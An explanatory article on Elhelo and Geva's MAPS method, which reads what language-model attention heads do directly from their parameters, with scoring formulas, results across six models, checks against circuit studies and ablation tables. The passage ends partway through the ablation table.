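# Amit Elhelo and MAPS: inferring what attention heads do from a language model's parameters

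## Who is Amit Elhelo, and what does it mean to read an attention head from its weights?

Amit Elhelo is a researcher at the Blavatnik School of Computer Science at Tel Aviv University who works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. With Mor Geva, Elhelo developed MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), a method for working out what attention heads do. These are the components of a language model that carry information from one place in a text to another. A large model has thousands of them, and their functions develop during training rather than being assigned by a designer. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) estimate those functions without feeding the model any text, using only its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training.

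Elhelo and Geva released the paper in December 2024, revised it in June 2025, and published it in the proceedings of the July 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Vienna. They also released their code and the mappings they had computed. The Technion NLP lab, a language-processing group at the Technion in Haifa, lists a talk by Elhelo on 12 January 2025 but gives no title. Little else about Elhelo is public. As of August 2026, Elhelo's author page in the ACL Anthology, the field's paper archive, held only the MAPS paper, which is technical throughout and takes no position on AI risk or governance. Geva, who is listed as Mor Pipek on her Tel Aviv University profile, has been a senior lecturer there since 2023. She had co-written three of the papers that MAPS builds on.

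### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and about 130,000 in Meta's Llama-3.1. The embedding matrix $E$ has one row for each token, a vector of $d$ numbers ($d$ is 1,024 in the medium-sized GPT-2). At the model's output, the unembedding matrix $U$ turns a vector of the same length into a score for every token, and the model gives higher-scoring tokens a higher probability of coming next. In GPT-2, $U$ is $E$ transposed, while many other models learn the two matrices separately.

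A transformer, the standard design for language models, has a stack of layers between these two ends. Each layer has an attention part with several heads and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP) that processes each text position on its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the stack in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each text position that starts as the embedding of the token there. Each head and each feed-forward layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of all these outputs. Multiplication by $U$ is linear, so the final scores break up into the same sum, apart from a rescaling step, and one can speak of a single head's contribution to a prediction.

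A head does two separable things: it selects positions to read from, and it transforms what it finds there. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of the $n$ positions in the text, each row being the residual stream vector at that position, and let $H$ be the number of heads in the layer. Then

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{X W_{QK} X^T}{\sqrt{d/H}}\right), \qquad Y = A X W_{VO}.$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ gives every pair of positions a score. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so row $i$ of $A$ shows how much position $i$ draws from each position. (In practice, a mask blocks later positions.) The product $AX$ mixes the residual stream vectors in those proportions, and $W_{VO}$ transforms the mixture into the output $Y$, which the head adds to the stream.

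Each of the two matrices is a product of two thinner ones. For instance, $W_{VO}$ is the product of a "value" matrix with $d$ rows and $d/H$ columns and an "output" matrix with the reverse shape. In GPT-2 medium, which has 16 heads per layer, $d/H$ is 64, so a head's $W_{VO}$ has about a million entries, but everything it carries has to pass through 64 numbers. Implementations never multiply the thin matrices together, because that would waste computation; people use the combined form to understand the head. Both combined matrices are the same for every input, and only $A$ changes with the text.

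### From $W_{VO}$ to a table of token pairs

Reading the entries of $W_{VO}$ directly doesn't show what a head does. Elhage and colleagues point out that if we rotated the residual stream's coordinates, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so no single coordinate has a meaning of its own. $E$ and $U$ solve this problem by linking directions in the stream to tokens.

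Suppose a head puts all its attention on one position, which holds the token "France", and suppose the vector there is still the plain embedding $\mathbf{e}_{\text{France}}$. The head then writes $\mathbf{e}_{\text{France}} W_{VO}$ into the stream. When $U$ converts the stream into scores, this addition changes the score of "Paris" by $\mathbf{e}_{\text{France}} W_{VO} \mathbf{u}_{\text{Paris}}$, where $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Paris}}$ is the column of $U$ for that token. Repeating the calculation for every source token and every target token gives the token-mapping matrix

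$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U,$$

with one row for each token the head might read and one column for each token it might promote. If "Paris" is among the highest entries in the row for "France", "Cairo" in the row for "Egypt", and so on down a list of countries, the head maps countries to capitals. A head that copies tokens has high values along the diagonal. A head that spreads its attention over several plain embeddings contributes a weighted average of their rows, with the weights coming from $A$.

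In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, this account is exact up to biases and normalisation (a step that rescales the vectors). In a deep model it is approximate for both the head's input and its output. When a head in layer 20 reads the position of "France", nineteen layers have already added to the vector there, and the head's output then passes through the later layers before it reaches $U$. The table captures only the direct route from a token through one head to the scores, so Elhelo and Geva ran the models to check how much of a head's behaviour that route accounts for.

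### The case against relying on inference

Most research on attention heads involves inference, or running the model on text. Researchers record where heads attend, or they change a head's output and see how the prediction changes. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace how changing heads' outputs became a key method for establishing cause and effect inside a transformer. Elhelo and Geva object to relying on inference alone for three reasons.

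Attention heads behave differently on different inputs, so a researcher who studies a head on one task may correctly describe its function there but miss its others. Finding all of them would mean running the model over a great many texts, possibly the entire training corpus. That takes a lot of computation, and it is impossible if the developer has not released the data. To interpret the results, researchers usually collect the texts that activate a component most strongly and look for what they share. The shared feature is often hard to find, and it can mislead because it may come from the sample of texts rather than the component.

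The point about coverage seems to me the hardest to answer, because no finite set of prompts can rule out a function that none of them triggers, whereas $M$ has a row for every token in the vocabulary. The point about varying behaviour is a weaker argument for using weights. $M$ lists what a head would promote for each token it might read, but which rows matter in a given sentence depends on $A$, which $M$ does not include. Lists of top-scoring tokens can also mislead, as examples can, because a reader may see a pattern that isn't there. Earlier work on feed-forward layers faced the same problem.

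### Weight reading before MAPS

Elhage and colleagues introduced the two matrices and the idea of expanding them into tables over tokens. They studied toy transformers with at most two layers, all of them attention layers. In a one-layer model they could read off skip-trigrams, which consist of a source token earlier in the text, the present token, and the next token whose probability the head changes. They also used the eigenvalues of the expanded matrix to summarize how much a head copies, since positive eigenvalues indicate groups of tokens that raise their own scores. By this measure, they counted 10 of 12 heads as copying to a significant degree.

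The tables also explained some odd errors. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one matrix links "keep" to "in" or "at", another links "keep" to "mind" or "bay", and neither takes in all three words. Elhage and colleagues lacked a good way to summarise the tables. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's table has about 2.5 billion entries. They searched for the largest entries and expected that better methods existed, but didn't settle on one.

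Separately, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) used the vocabulary to interpret feed-forward layers. Their paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated each layer as a store of paired vectors, called keys and values. A key responds to some pattern in the text, and the stronger the response, the more of the matching value the layer adds to the stream. They multiplied each value by the output embedding to rank the vocabulary, then compared the top token with the word that followed the text that most activated the matching key. In a 16-layer model, the two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. One explanation they offered is that lower layers do not work in the space of output tokens. If so, MAPS and any other method that multiplies by $U$ will have trouble with early layers.

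In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) had graduate students search the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each value vector, not just the top one, for shared concepts such as "breakfast" or "pronouns". The students did the same for random vectors as a control. In GPT-2 they tied 37% of the tokens to a concept, against 16% for the random vectors; in a second model, they tied 55.1% and 22.7%. So the signal is real, but people do find some patterns in noise. The paper also split a value vector's effect on a token into a static score, which depends only on the weights, and a coefficient that depends on the input. An attention head divides similarly into $M$, which depends only on the weights, and $A$, which depends on the input. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse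 Autoencoders* (2025) compares value vectors with features obtained by training a separate network.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, joined the two lines and extended them to all the main weight matrices of a full-sized transformer. Their argument also gives a reason to use the table in deeper layers, where the stream no longer holds plain embeddings. Take a model in which $U = E^T$. Multiplying the stream by $E^T$ expresses it as scores over the vocabulary, and a suitable matrix $E'$, with $E^T E' = I$, converts the scores back. Inserting this pair changes nothing, so

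$$X W_{VO} E^T = (X E^T)(E' W_{VO} E^T).$$

The bracket on the right maps vocabulary scores to vocabulary scores at any layer. In practice, Dar and colleagues replaced the exact inverse $E'$ with $E$, because people can only read the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and with the standard exact inverse the top entries represented the original vector poorly. The substitution gives $E W_{VO} E^T$, which is $M$ for a model with a shared embedding.

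That paper gives only limited evidence about attention heads. Dar and colleagues picked a few of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads by hand and printed the 50 highest-scoring token pairs for each, finding heads for gender, geography, spelling and parts of speech. These examples show that some heads are readable, but not how many. Elhelo and Geva also object to taking the top pairs from the whole table, because tokens with long embedding vectors are overrepresented and many of the pairs may come from only a few source tokens.

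In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black instead used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction from the input, scales it and writes one direction to the output. They projected the singular vectors of heads and feed-forward matrices onto the vocabulary and had a language model interpret the resulting token lists. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits them with noticing that such directions are often interpretable. Later work has split whole heads along them (*Beyond Components*) or applied the decomposition to feed-forward weights (*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*). In Elhelo and Geva's view, the 2022 work lacks the mapping from input to output. For example, a reader who sees a list of capital cities can't tell whether the head produces them from countries, from other capitals or from something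 else.

The closest forerunner of MAPS, *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023), did examine that mapping, searching for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". Gould and colleagues changed the table by passing the embeddings through the model's first feed-forward layer before applying the head's matrix, as Elhelo and Geva later did for five of their six models. The test covered eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. A head passed for a given token if it scored the successor above every other token in the same sequence, and it counted as a successor head if it passed for more than half of all the tokens. Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The test is fairly lenient, because "Tuesday" has to outscore only the other six days, not the rest of the vocabulary.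 Still, a computer could calculate the score for every head in a model without anyone reading lists of tokens.

It covered only one relation, though. In other work, researchers mostly used the table to confirm what they had already learned by other means about particular heads, usually within a single circuit (a group of components that together carry out one task). Kevin Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 for heads in GPT-2 small that copy people's names. Elhelo and Geva made the table their main tool. They applied it to every head in six models, scoring how often each head promotes the right target for lists of token pairs that express 20 operations, and they added a second procedure for operations that nobody had listed in advance.

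## How does MAPS score a head for an operation named in advance, and what did it find?

To score a head for an operation, Elhelo and Geva first write the operation out as a list of word pairs, which they call a relation. "Country to capital" becomes (France, Paris), (Egypt, Cairo) and so on. They prepared 20 relations in four categories:

| Category | Relations |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic | copying a word; copying a name; word to first letter; word to last letter; year to following year |
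| Knowledge | country to capital; country to language; object to superclass (tiger, animal); product to company (Xbox, Microsoft); work to location (chef, kitchen) |
| Linguistic | adjective to comparative; adjective to superlative; noun to pronoun (Anna, she); verb to past tense; word to antonym; word to synonym; word to homophone (steal, steel); word to compound (hot, hotdog) |
| Translation | English to French; English to Spanish |

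The countries, capitals and languages come from Wikidata, a public database. The words to copy are 500 picked at random from the top 10,000 in a list of frequent English words. Elhelo and Geva used ChatGPT to write several of the other lists and to extend some from earlier research, then checked its pairs by hand.

### From word pairs to a score

For one relation and one head, the procedure runs as follows:

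1. Put a space before each word, split it with the model's own tokenizer, and keep the pair only if both words are single tokens.
2. Take the embedding of the source token (the first word) and, in most models, pass it through the first feed-forward layer.
3. Multiply the result by $W_{VO}$ and then by $U$. This gives the source token's row of $M$, with a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Count a hit if the target token (the second word) has one of the $k$ highest scores in that row.
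5. Divide the hits by the number of pairs. If the result reaches 15%, the head counts as a relation head for that relation.

In symbols, let $\mathcal{D}_R$ be the pairs that remain for relation $R$, and let $\mathbf{m}_s$ be the row of $M$ for source token $s$. The relation score is

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_R|} \sum_{(s,t)\in\mathcal{D}_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \in \mathrm{topk}(\mathbf{m}_s)\,\right],$$

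where the bracketed term is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Some heads do the reverse and lower the score of the related token. To find these, Elhelo and Geva keep the same pairs and look at the top $k$ tokens of $-\mathbf{m}_s$, which are the tokens the head pushes down hardest. A head that suppresses capitals has "Paris" near the bottom of its row for "France".

The single-token rule limits which relations each model can be tested on, because Elhelo and Geva drop any list left with 30 pairs or fewer. GPT-2 and Phi-2 lose the two translation lists, leaving 18 relations each. Pythia loses those plus superlatives, compounds and products, leaving 15, and Llama-3.1 loses only the years, leaving 19. The rule also biases the lists towards common words, since tokenizers tend to give frequent words a single token and split rare ones.

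The first feed-forward layer matters because it changes the embedding a lot before it reaches most heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) switched off GPT-2 small's feed-forward layers one at a time, and the first was the only one whose removal greatly reduced the model's performance on their task. So Elhelo and Geva apply this layer, along with the normalisation step before it, in every model except Llama-3.1 70B, where they got better results without it. They also skip it for heads in the first layer, which run before it.

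They set $k$ to 10 for most relations in GPT-2, Phi-2 and Pythia, and to 1 for the two copying relations, which they wanted to measure more strictly. For Llama they used 25 and 3, because its larger vocabulary has more ways to write the same thing. It has at least 13 tokens for "water", including German, French and Spanish ones, while GPT-2's has 5. A head could fill its top 10 with variants of the right answer and still miss the one on the list. The larger $k$ does not make the test easier to pass by luck, because 25 of 130,000 tokens is about the same fraction as 10 of 50,000.

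### Is 15% too low?

GPT-2's tokenizer leaves 43 country-capital pairs. To count as a country-to-capital head, a head needs hits on at least 15 per cent of them, which means 7. It can miss the other 36, but 7 hits is still far more than chance would produce. A random token lands in the top 10 of a 50,257-token vocabulary about once in 5,000 tries, so a head with random rows would average fewer than 0.01 hits over the whole list.

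Related words have similar embeddings, so a table built from $E$ and $U$ might match countries with capitals whatever the head's weights were. To check, Elhelo and Geva replaced each head's $W_{VO}$ with a matrix of random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the real matrices in that layer, and ran the same scoring. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 of the trained heads. No random matrix passed in the other five models. They note that this result would have justified an even lower threshold, but they kept 15% so that a relation head would encode a substantial part of its list.

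The check rules out the embeddings as the whole explanation, but a head could still pass by promoting the same targets for every input. A head that promotes the same ten capitals for every country would match ten of the 43 pairs, or 23%, without linking any country to its own capital. With $k = 25$ and Llama's 45 pairs, a head that promotes the same 25 capitals would score 56%. Noun to pronoun is even more vulnerable, since a few pronouns are the targets for about 250 nouns. Random matrices can't reveal this problem because they don't favour capitals or pronouns as a group. Scoring each head on shuffled pairs such as (France, Cairo) would reveal it, but the baseline doesn't include that. Gould and colleagues' test for successor heads is stricter because it ranks the members of a sequence against one another.

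This doubt applies to heads that score a little above the threshold and doesn't affect the high scores. The best country-to-capital head in GPT-2 xl scores 0.98, which means it has the right capital in its top ten for 42 of the 43 countries. The counts of relation heads are therefore more doubtful than the existence of strong ones.

### The map of six models

Elhelo and Geva scored every head in six open models released between 2019 and 2024: GPT-2 xl, Microsoft's Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia (a family of models built for research) and two sizes of Llama-3.1. The number of heads per model ranges from 1,024 to 5,120, with the most in Llama-3.1 70B. The table gives the number of relation heads for seven of the relations. The number in brackets is the highest score that any head in the model reached, which the paper does not list for Phi-2.

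| Model | Name copying | Country to capital | Adjective to comparative | Verb to past tense | Word to first letter | Word to synonym | Word to homophone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 71 (0.92) | 60 (0.98) | 45 (0.88) | 15 (0.28) | 4 (0.32) | 7 (0.21) | 0 (0.02) |
| Phi-2 | 25 | 17 | 47 | 27 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 (0.96) | 26 (0.97) | 27 (0.77) | 17 (0.81) | 13 (0.67) | 3 (0.36) | 0 (0.05) |
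| Pythia 12B | 23 (0.65) | 31 (0.97) | 28 (0.95) | 28 (0.54) | 13 (0.75) | 7 (0.35) | 0 (0.07) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 (0.71) | 5 (0.49) | 8 (0.60) | 8 (0.73) | 15 (0.89) | 1 (0.17) | 0 (0.08) |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14 (0.83) | 26 (0.87) | 25 (0.57) | 18 (0.81) | 19 (0.95) | 2 (0.27) | 2 (0.16) |

In every model the relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, as earlier results for feed-forward layers would suggest. Some relations have many heads in almost every model, while homophones and last letters have almost none. A model with few heads for an operation may still be able to perform it, because the feed-forward layers or several heads in sequence could carry it out.

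Many heads pass for more than one relation. In GPT-2 xl, the counts for the 18 relations add up to 435, though only 250 heads passed. Elhelo and Geva report that 38% of classified heads in GPT-2 xl span at least two of the four categories, compared with 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models, and 11% in both Llama models. They conclude that smaller models tend to implement more functions per head, with Llama-3.1 8B an exception that its architecture might explain.

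There is little evidence that model size affects the share. It stays the same within each family, although Pythia 12B is nearly twice as large as Pythia 6.9B and the larger Llama is almost nine times as large as the smaller one. The share varies only between families, which also differ in their training data, their tokenizers and the relations Elhelo and Geva could test. Pythia, for example, had no translation lists, so its heads could span one fewer category.

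Suppression is common. Between 20% and 36% of the classified heads suppress at least one relation, and some do so very precisely. One head in Pythia 12B has a suppression score of 1.00 for name copying. Since $k$ is 1 for this relation, the score means that when the head reads any of the 113 names on the list, it lowers that name more than any other token in the vocabulary. In Phi-2, 29 heads suppress the comparative of the adjective they read, and 47 promote it.

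The Llama models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value matrices to save memory. Heads in the same group often implement the same relation, or one promotes what another suppresses. This makes sense because their $W_{VO}$ matrices share a value matrix and differ only in their output matrices. The heads therefore extract the same information from a position, and none can use what the value matrix discards, but two of them can write the same answer with opposite signs.

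### Do different models learn the same heads?

Elhelo and Geva found that for several relations, the best heads in different models reach similar scores. They take this as support for the universality hypothesis, the idea that separately trained networks learn similar features and circuits. Gould and colleagues had argued for a weak form of this hypothesis based on their work on successor heads.

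The full set of scores supports the claim that the six models encode each relation to a similar degree for only some relations. The best country-to-capital heads in GPT-2 xl and the Pythia models score almost equally well, but the best one in Llama-3.1 8B scores only 0.49. The top score for first letters ranges from 0.32 in GPT-2 xl to 0.95 in Llama-3.1 70B, and the top score for past tenses ranges from 0.28 to 0.81. All six models do seem to have heads for most of these relations.

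A shared function in $W_{VO}$ also doesn't determine how a head finds its input. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models of about a billion active parameters on sequences of days, months and numbers, which all three continue correctly 76% to 81% of the time. In two of them, OLMo and OLMoE, the top candidates for successor heads put at least 78% of their attention on the latest item, as Gould and colleagues had described. The top candidate in Pythia 1B puts 91% on the token before that item and 7% on the item itself. Candidates were chosen by attention alone, so this head may not be Pythia's real successor head. Still, models that give the same answers can route information differently.

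### One relation, many heads

Within a model, the scores for a relation fall gradually from head to head, with no sharp gap between a few strong heads and the rest. In GPT-2 xl, 60 heads (one in twenty) score above the threshold for capitals, and others below it still get a few capitals right.

Elhelo and Geva point out that this matters for attempts to locate and edit knowledge in a model. An editing method changes a small set of weights so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question but otherwise behaves as before. If dozens of heads each map France to Paris, editing one leaves the others unchanged. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes the related puzzle of why changing one layer, or a few neighbouring ones, works at all when knowledge is distributed over redundant pathways.

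Part of the answer may be that the heads read the same input. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) traces how GPT-2 medium completes "The capital of France is". Feed-forward layers, especially the first, build up the vector at the country's position, and seven later heads read that vector and promote the capital. Editing the feed-forward layers could therefore change what all seven heads read without changing any head's own mapping. Such an edit might still fail on some prompts. *One Mask to Rule Them All* cites research by Xie and colleagues in which edited models went back to the old fact when given adversarial prompts. One of the causes was certain attention heads in later layers, which is where MAPS finds most of its relation heads.

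*Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) argues for editing attention along with the feed-forward layers, based on a causal test on Qwen2.5-7B. In that test, attention contributed most to factual recall in the first five layers and little after that. This seems to conflict with the MAPS maps because the two methods measure different things. The causal test measures any effect on the answer, including the effect of information that an early head passes to later layers, whereas $M$ contains only what a head adds directly to the output scores.

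A high relation score wouldn't by itself make a head the right place to intervene. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined heads selected by probing, which means training a small classifier to detect a concept in each head's output. These heads were no better than others for changing what the model wrote, and only slightly better than randomly chosen heads on multiple-choice scores. MAPS selects heads differently, so the result may not apply to it, but anyone who wants to edit relation heads would have to show that the choice of heads matters.

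A count of heads may also overstate the redundancy. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds weak signs that several heads that all attend to the previous token read from different subspaces of the residual stream. Sixty capital heads could likewise be picking up partly different cues.

### Heads that circuit research had already found

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium were useful for testing MAPS because other researchers had already worked out what some of their heads do by running the models. Wang and colleagues studied sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. GPT-2 small completes them with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Three of these, the name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Two others, the negative name movers, make the name they attend to less likely,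 perhaps to limit confident mistakes.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the copying with a measure much like the relation score. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first feed-forward layer, multiplied it by the head's $W_{VO}$ and by $U$, and counted how often the same name was among the top five tokens. The three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. Elhelo and Geva's version is stricter, because the name must rank first, and it needs no input sentence. It labelled all three name movers as name-copying heads and both negative name movers as name-suppressing heads.

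The backup heads were a harder test. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these backups. MAPS found six, missing one that copies names and one that suppresses them. That is a good result for a method that doesn't involve running the model with heads disabled, and it suggests that the backups' ability to copy is in the weights even before the name movers are disabled.

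Elhelo and Geva also report 25 heads in GPT-2 small that do similar things and that earlier analyses had not recognised. They don't list the 25, which may include suppression heads as well as name-copying heads. In their appendix, they count 21 name-copying heads beyond the three name movers, but Wang and colleagues had already described six of these as backups, so 15 are new. Including the name movers and the backups, 24 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads copy names.

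For GPT-2 medium, Elhelo and Geva compared MAPS's labels with the work of Merullo and colleagues, who found that the model reuses its heads across tasks. Merullo and colleagues compared the name task with one where the model must recall the colour of an object mentioned earlier, and 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same. The shared heads included the movers, which copy names in one task and colours in the other. Four of the seven heads that promote capitals were also movers. Elhelo and Geva excluded five heads that Merullo and colleagues mark as movers in a diagram, because they could find no explanation for the label. MAPS labelled all the other movers as name-copying heads and all seven capital heads as country-to-capital heads.

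The 46 additional heads in GPT-2 medium are the sum of 31 that copy names and 15 that map countries to capitals. A head that does both would be counted twice, and the known heads often do both, so the number of distinct heads is probably lower. One head can do both because its row for "John" can have "John" at the top while its row for "France" has "Paris". Many of the known name-mover heads also pass the test for languages or for the following year.

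The new heads may be correct even though the circuit studies left them out. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that matter in one kind of sentence, and a head that can copy names has no effect in a sentence where it attends to something else. Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small, one of the new heads, copies names far more reliably after some prompts than after others.

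## Do the labels match what heads do when the model runs?

A relation score is calculated on the assumption that a head puts all its attention on the source token and that the representation there is close to that token's embedding. Either part of this assumption can fail when the model runs. Elhelo and Geva therefore ran five of their six models (all but Phi-2). They compared each head's score with its actual output, repeated the comparison for names that span several tokens, and switched heads off to see which tasks the model could no longer do.

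### Comparing weights with outputs

For each pair in a relation, they put the source word in a short prompt, such as "This is a document about France", and recorded the vector $\mathbf{y}_s$ that the head wrote at the source token's position. The pair counts as a hit if the target is among the top $k$ tokens once $U$ has turned this vector into scores, with the same $k$ as before. The dynamic score is the share of pairs that are hits:

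$$\phi^*_R(h) = \frac{\left|\{(s,t)\in\mathcal{D}_R : t \in \mathrm{topk}(\mathbf{y}_s U)\}\right|}{|\mathcal{D}_R|}.$$

The other three templates were "No France means no", "The story of France contains" and "When I think about France I think about". None of them asks for a capital, so a head scores well only if it promotes "Paris" anyway. A prompt with just the word "France" would have been simpler, but models often give the first token a lot of attention whatever it is, which could distort the result.

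For each relation, Elhelo and Geva correlated the two scores across all the heads in a model, once with normal attention and once with each head allowed to attend only to the source token. The restricted version tests whether the embedding is a good stand-in for the vector the head receives after earlier layers have changed it. The normal version also tests whether the head attends to the source token. Each cell of the table gives the restricted correlation first and the normal one second.

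| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-2 xl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.62 | 0.97 / 0.70 |
| Copying a word | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.45 | 0.95 / 0.65 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.98 / 0.88 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 0.68 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.20 |
| Work to location | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.73 |

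With restricted attention, the correlation is at least 0.71 for 16 of Llama-3.1 8B's 19 relations and at least 0.9 for 14 of GPT-2 xl's 18. So the weights usually predict what a head writes when it reads the source token, even in deep layers where the residual stream no longer holds plain embeddings. With normal attention, the correlations change little for most relations in Llama-3.1 8B, but many fall in Pythia and GPT-2 xl. The drop can be even larger for suppression. For heads that suppress pronouns in GPT-2 xl, the correlation falls from 0.92 to 0.34.

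Some of the weak correlations come from relations that hardly any head performs. The best work-to-location head in Llama-3.1 8B scores only 0.10, below the threshold, so there is little behavior to predict from the weights.

Only 3 of Llama-3.1 8B's 1,024 heads pass the threshold for name copying. If most of the others score near zero on both measures, a few heads could produce much of the 0.95 correlation. A correlation also doesn't show that the two scores are equally large, since it would be the same if every dynamic score were half the weight-based one. The p-values add little, because with so many heads even a correlation of 0.04, for suppressing homophones in GPT-2 xl, has a p-value below 0.003.

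### Why context matters

Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small has a relation score of 0.88 for copying names. Its dynamic score is only 0.23 when a name follows "This is a document about", but rises to 0.92 when the prompt gives two examples of copying ("John->John; Donna-> Donna") and then the name followed by another arrow. Elhelo and Geva suggest that the difference comes from how much attention the head gives the name. They took the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small that the earlier circuit study had not identified and made each one attend only to the name. The relation and dynamic scores then had a correlation of 0.94.

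The difference is easy to see in symbols. Suppose position $j$ holds the source token $s$, the head gives that position the attention weight $a_j$, and the stream vector there is $\mathbf{x}_j$. Leaving aside biases and normalisation, the position adds

$$a_j\,\mathbf{x}_j W_{VO}\,\mathbf{u}_t$$

to the score of target $t$. The matching entry of $M$ is $\mathbf{e}_s W_{VO}\mathbf{u}_t$. It puts the embedding (after the first feed-forward layer, in most models) in place of $\mathbf{x}_j$, and it omits $a_j$ altogether. The attention weight depends on $W_{QK}$, which MAPS does not analyse. Elhelo and Geva list this among the method's limitations and suggest extending it to $W_{QK}$, which might help in writing prompts that bring out one of a head's functions rather than another.

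In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measure both things that $M$ leaves out. They run a model over a corpus and record how much a head attends, on average, from each kind of token to each other kind, and the average vector that each kind of token supplies. From these averages they predict the head's output in a particular context. The error splits into two parts, one from unusual attention and one from vectors that the context has changed.

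In three Pythia models, Adler and colleagues could replace every head with a table of its averages from real text early in training without affecting the loss. The losses with and without the replacement diverged at around the stage when models learn to continue sequences that appeared earlier in the prompt, and the gap then widened. By the end of training, even these averages miss some of what heads contribute to predictions. Running each token through the model by itself predicted its average vector less well than the corpus averages did, and the disadvantage grew in deeper layers. MAPS uses a still simpler substitute for that vector.

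$M$ also omits the bias terms of the value and output matrices. Attention weights add up to one, so the value bias adds the same vector to a head's output whatever the head reads. This vector could push a target into or out of the top $k$. The dynamic score includes the value bias, and the restricted correlations in GPT-2 xl are still high, so the value bias seems to matter little for most relations. Both scores omit the output bias, so the comparison doesn't measure its effect.

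### Names of several tokens

MAPS can score only single tokens, but many names span several. The model combines these tokens in its early layers, and no row of $M$ corresponds to the result. To test whether the labels also apply to multi-token words, Elhelo and Geva collected new pairs with multi-token source words for 11 relations. They computed dynamic scores for these pairs in GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models, using the "This is a document about" prompt, and correlated them with the relation scores from single-token words.

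They made 64 comparisons, counting restricted and normal attention separately. In 53 of them, the correlation was higher than in the single-token case or no more than 0.05 lower. In the other 11, it fell by up to 0.13 but stayed at 0.63 or above. For capitals in Pythia 12B, for example, the correlation went from 0.94 to 0.93 with restricted attention and from 0.85 to 0.87 with normal attention.

This is good evidence that the heads respond to the country rather than to one token. But the correlation was already weak in some of the 53 cases. For name copying in Pythia 12B with normal attention, it fell from 0.38 to 0.33. The labels aren't much less reliable for names of several tokens, but the problem of context remains.

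### Switching heads off

A head can promote the right token even when the model would predict that token without it. To test whether the models depend on these heads, Elhelo and Geva wrote prompts for 13 relations. Most were phrases to complete, such as "The capital of France is", but the past-tense prompts gave a few worked examples followed by a new verb. They ranked the heads by their score for the relation and set the outputs of the highest-scoring ones to zero at the last position of the prompt. They removed up to 150 heads (250 in Llama-3.1 70B), all with scores above zero, and stopped early if accuracy reached zero.

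They made two comparisons. In one, they removed the same number of random heads from outside the set and averaged the results over five draws. In the other, they removed the relation heads and tested the model on up to five control tasks for other relations. The table shows some of the clearest results and some of the most awkward. The third column gives the number of heads that pass the 15% threshold for the relation.

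| Model and relation | Heads removed | Heads over 15% | Accuracy before → after | After random removal | Control tasks before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 31 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 150 | 28 | 0.91 → 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |
| Pythia 6.9B, adjective to comparative | 124 | 27 | 0.52 → 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.68 → 0.51 |
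| GPT-2 xl, object to superclass | 99 | 17 | 0.71 → 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, country to capital | 19 | 5 | 0.89 → 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
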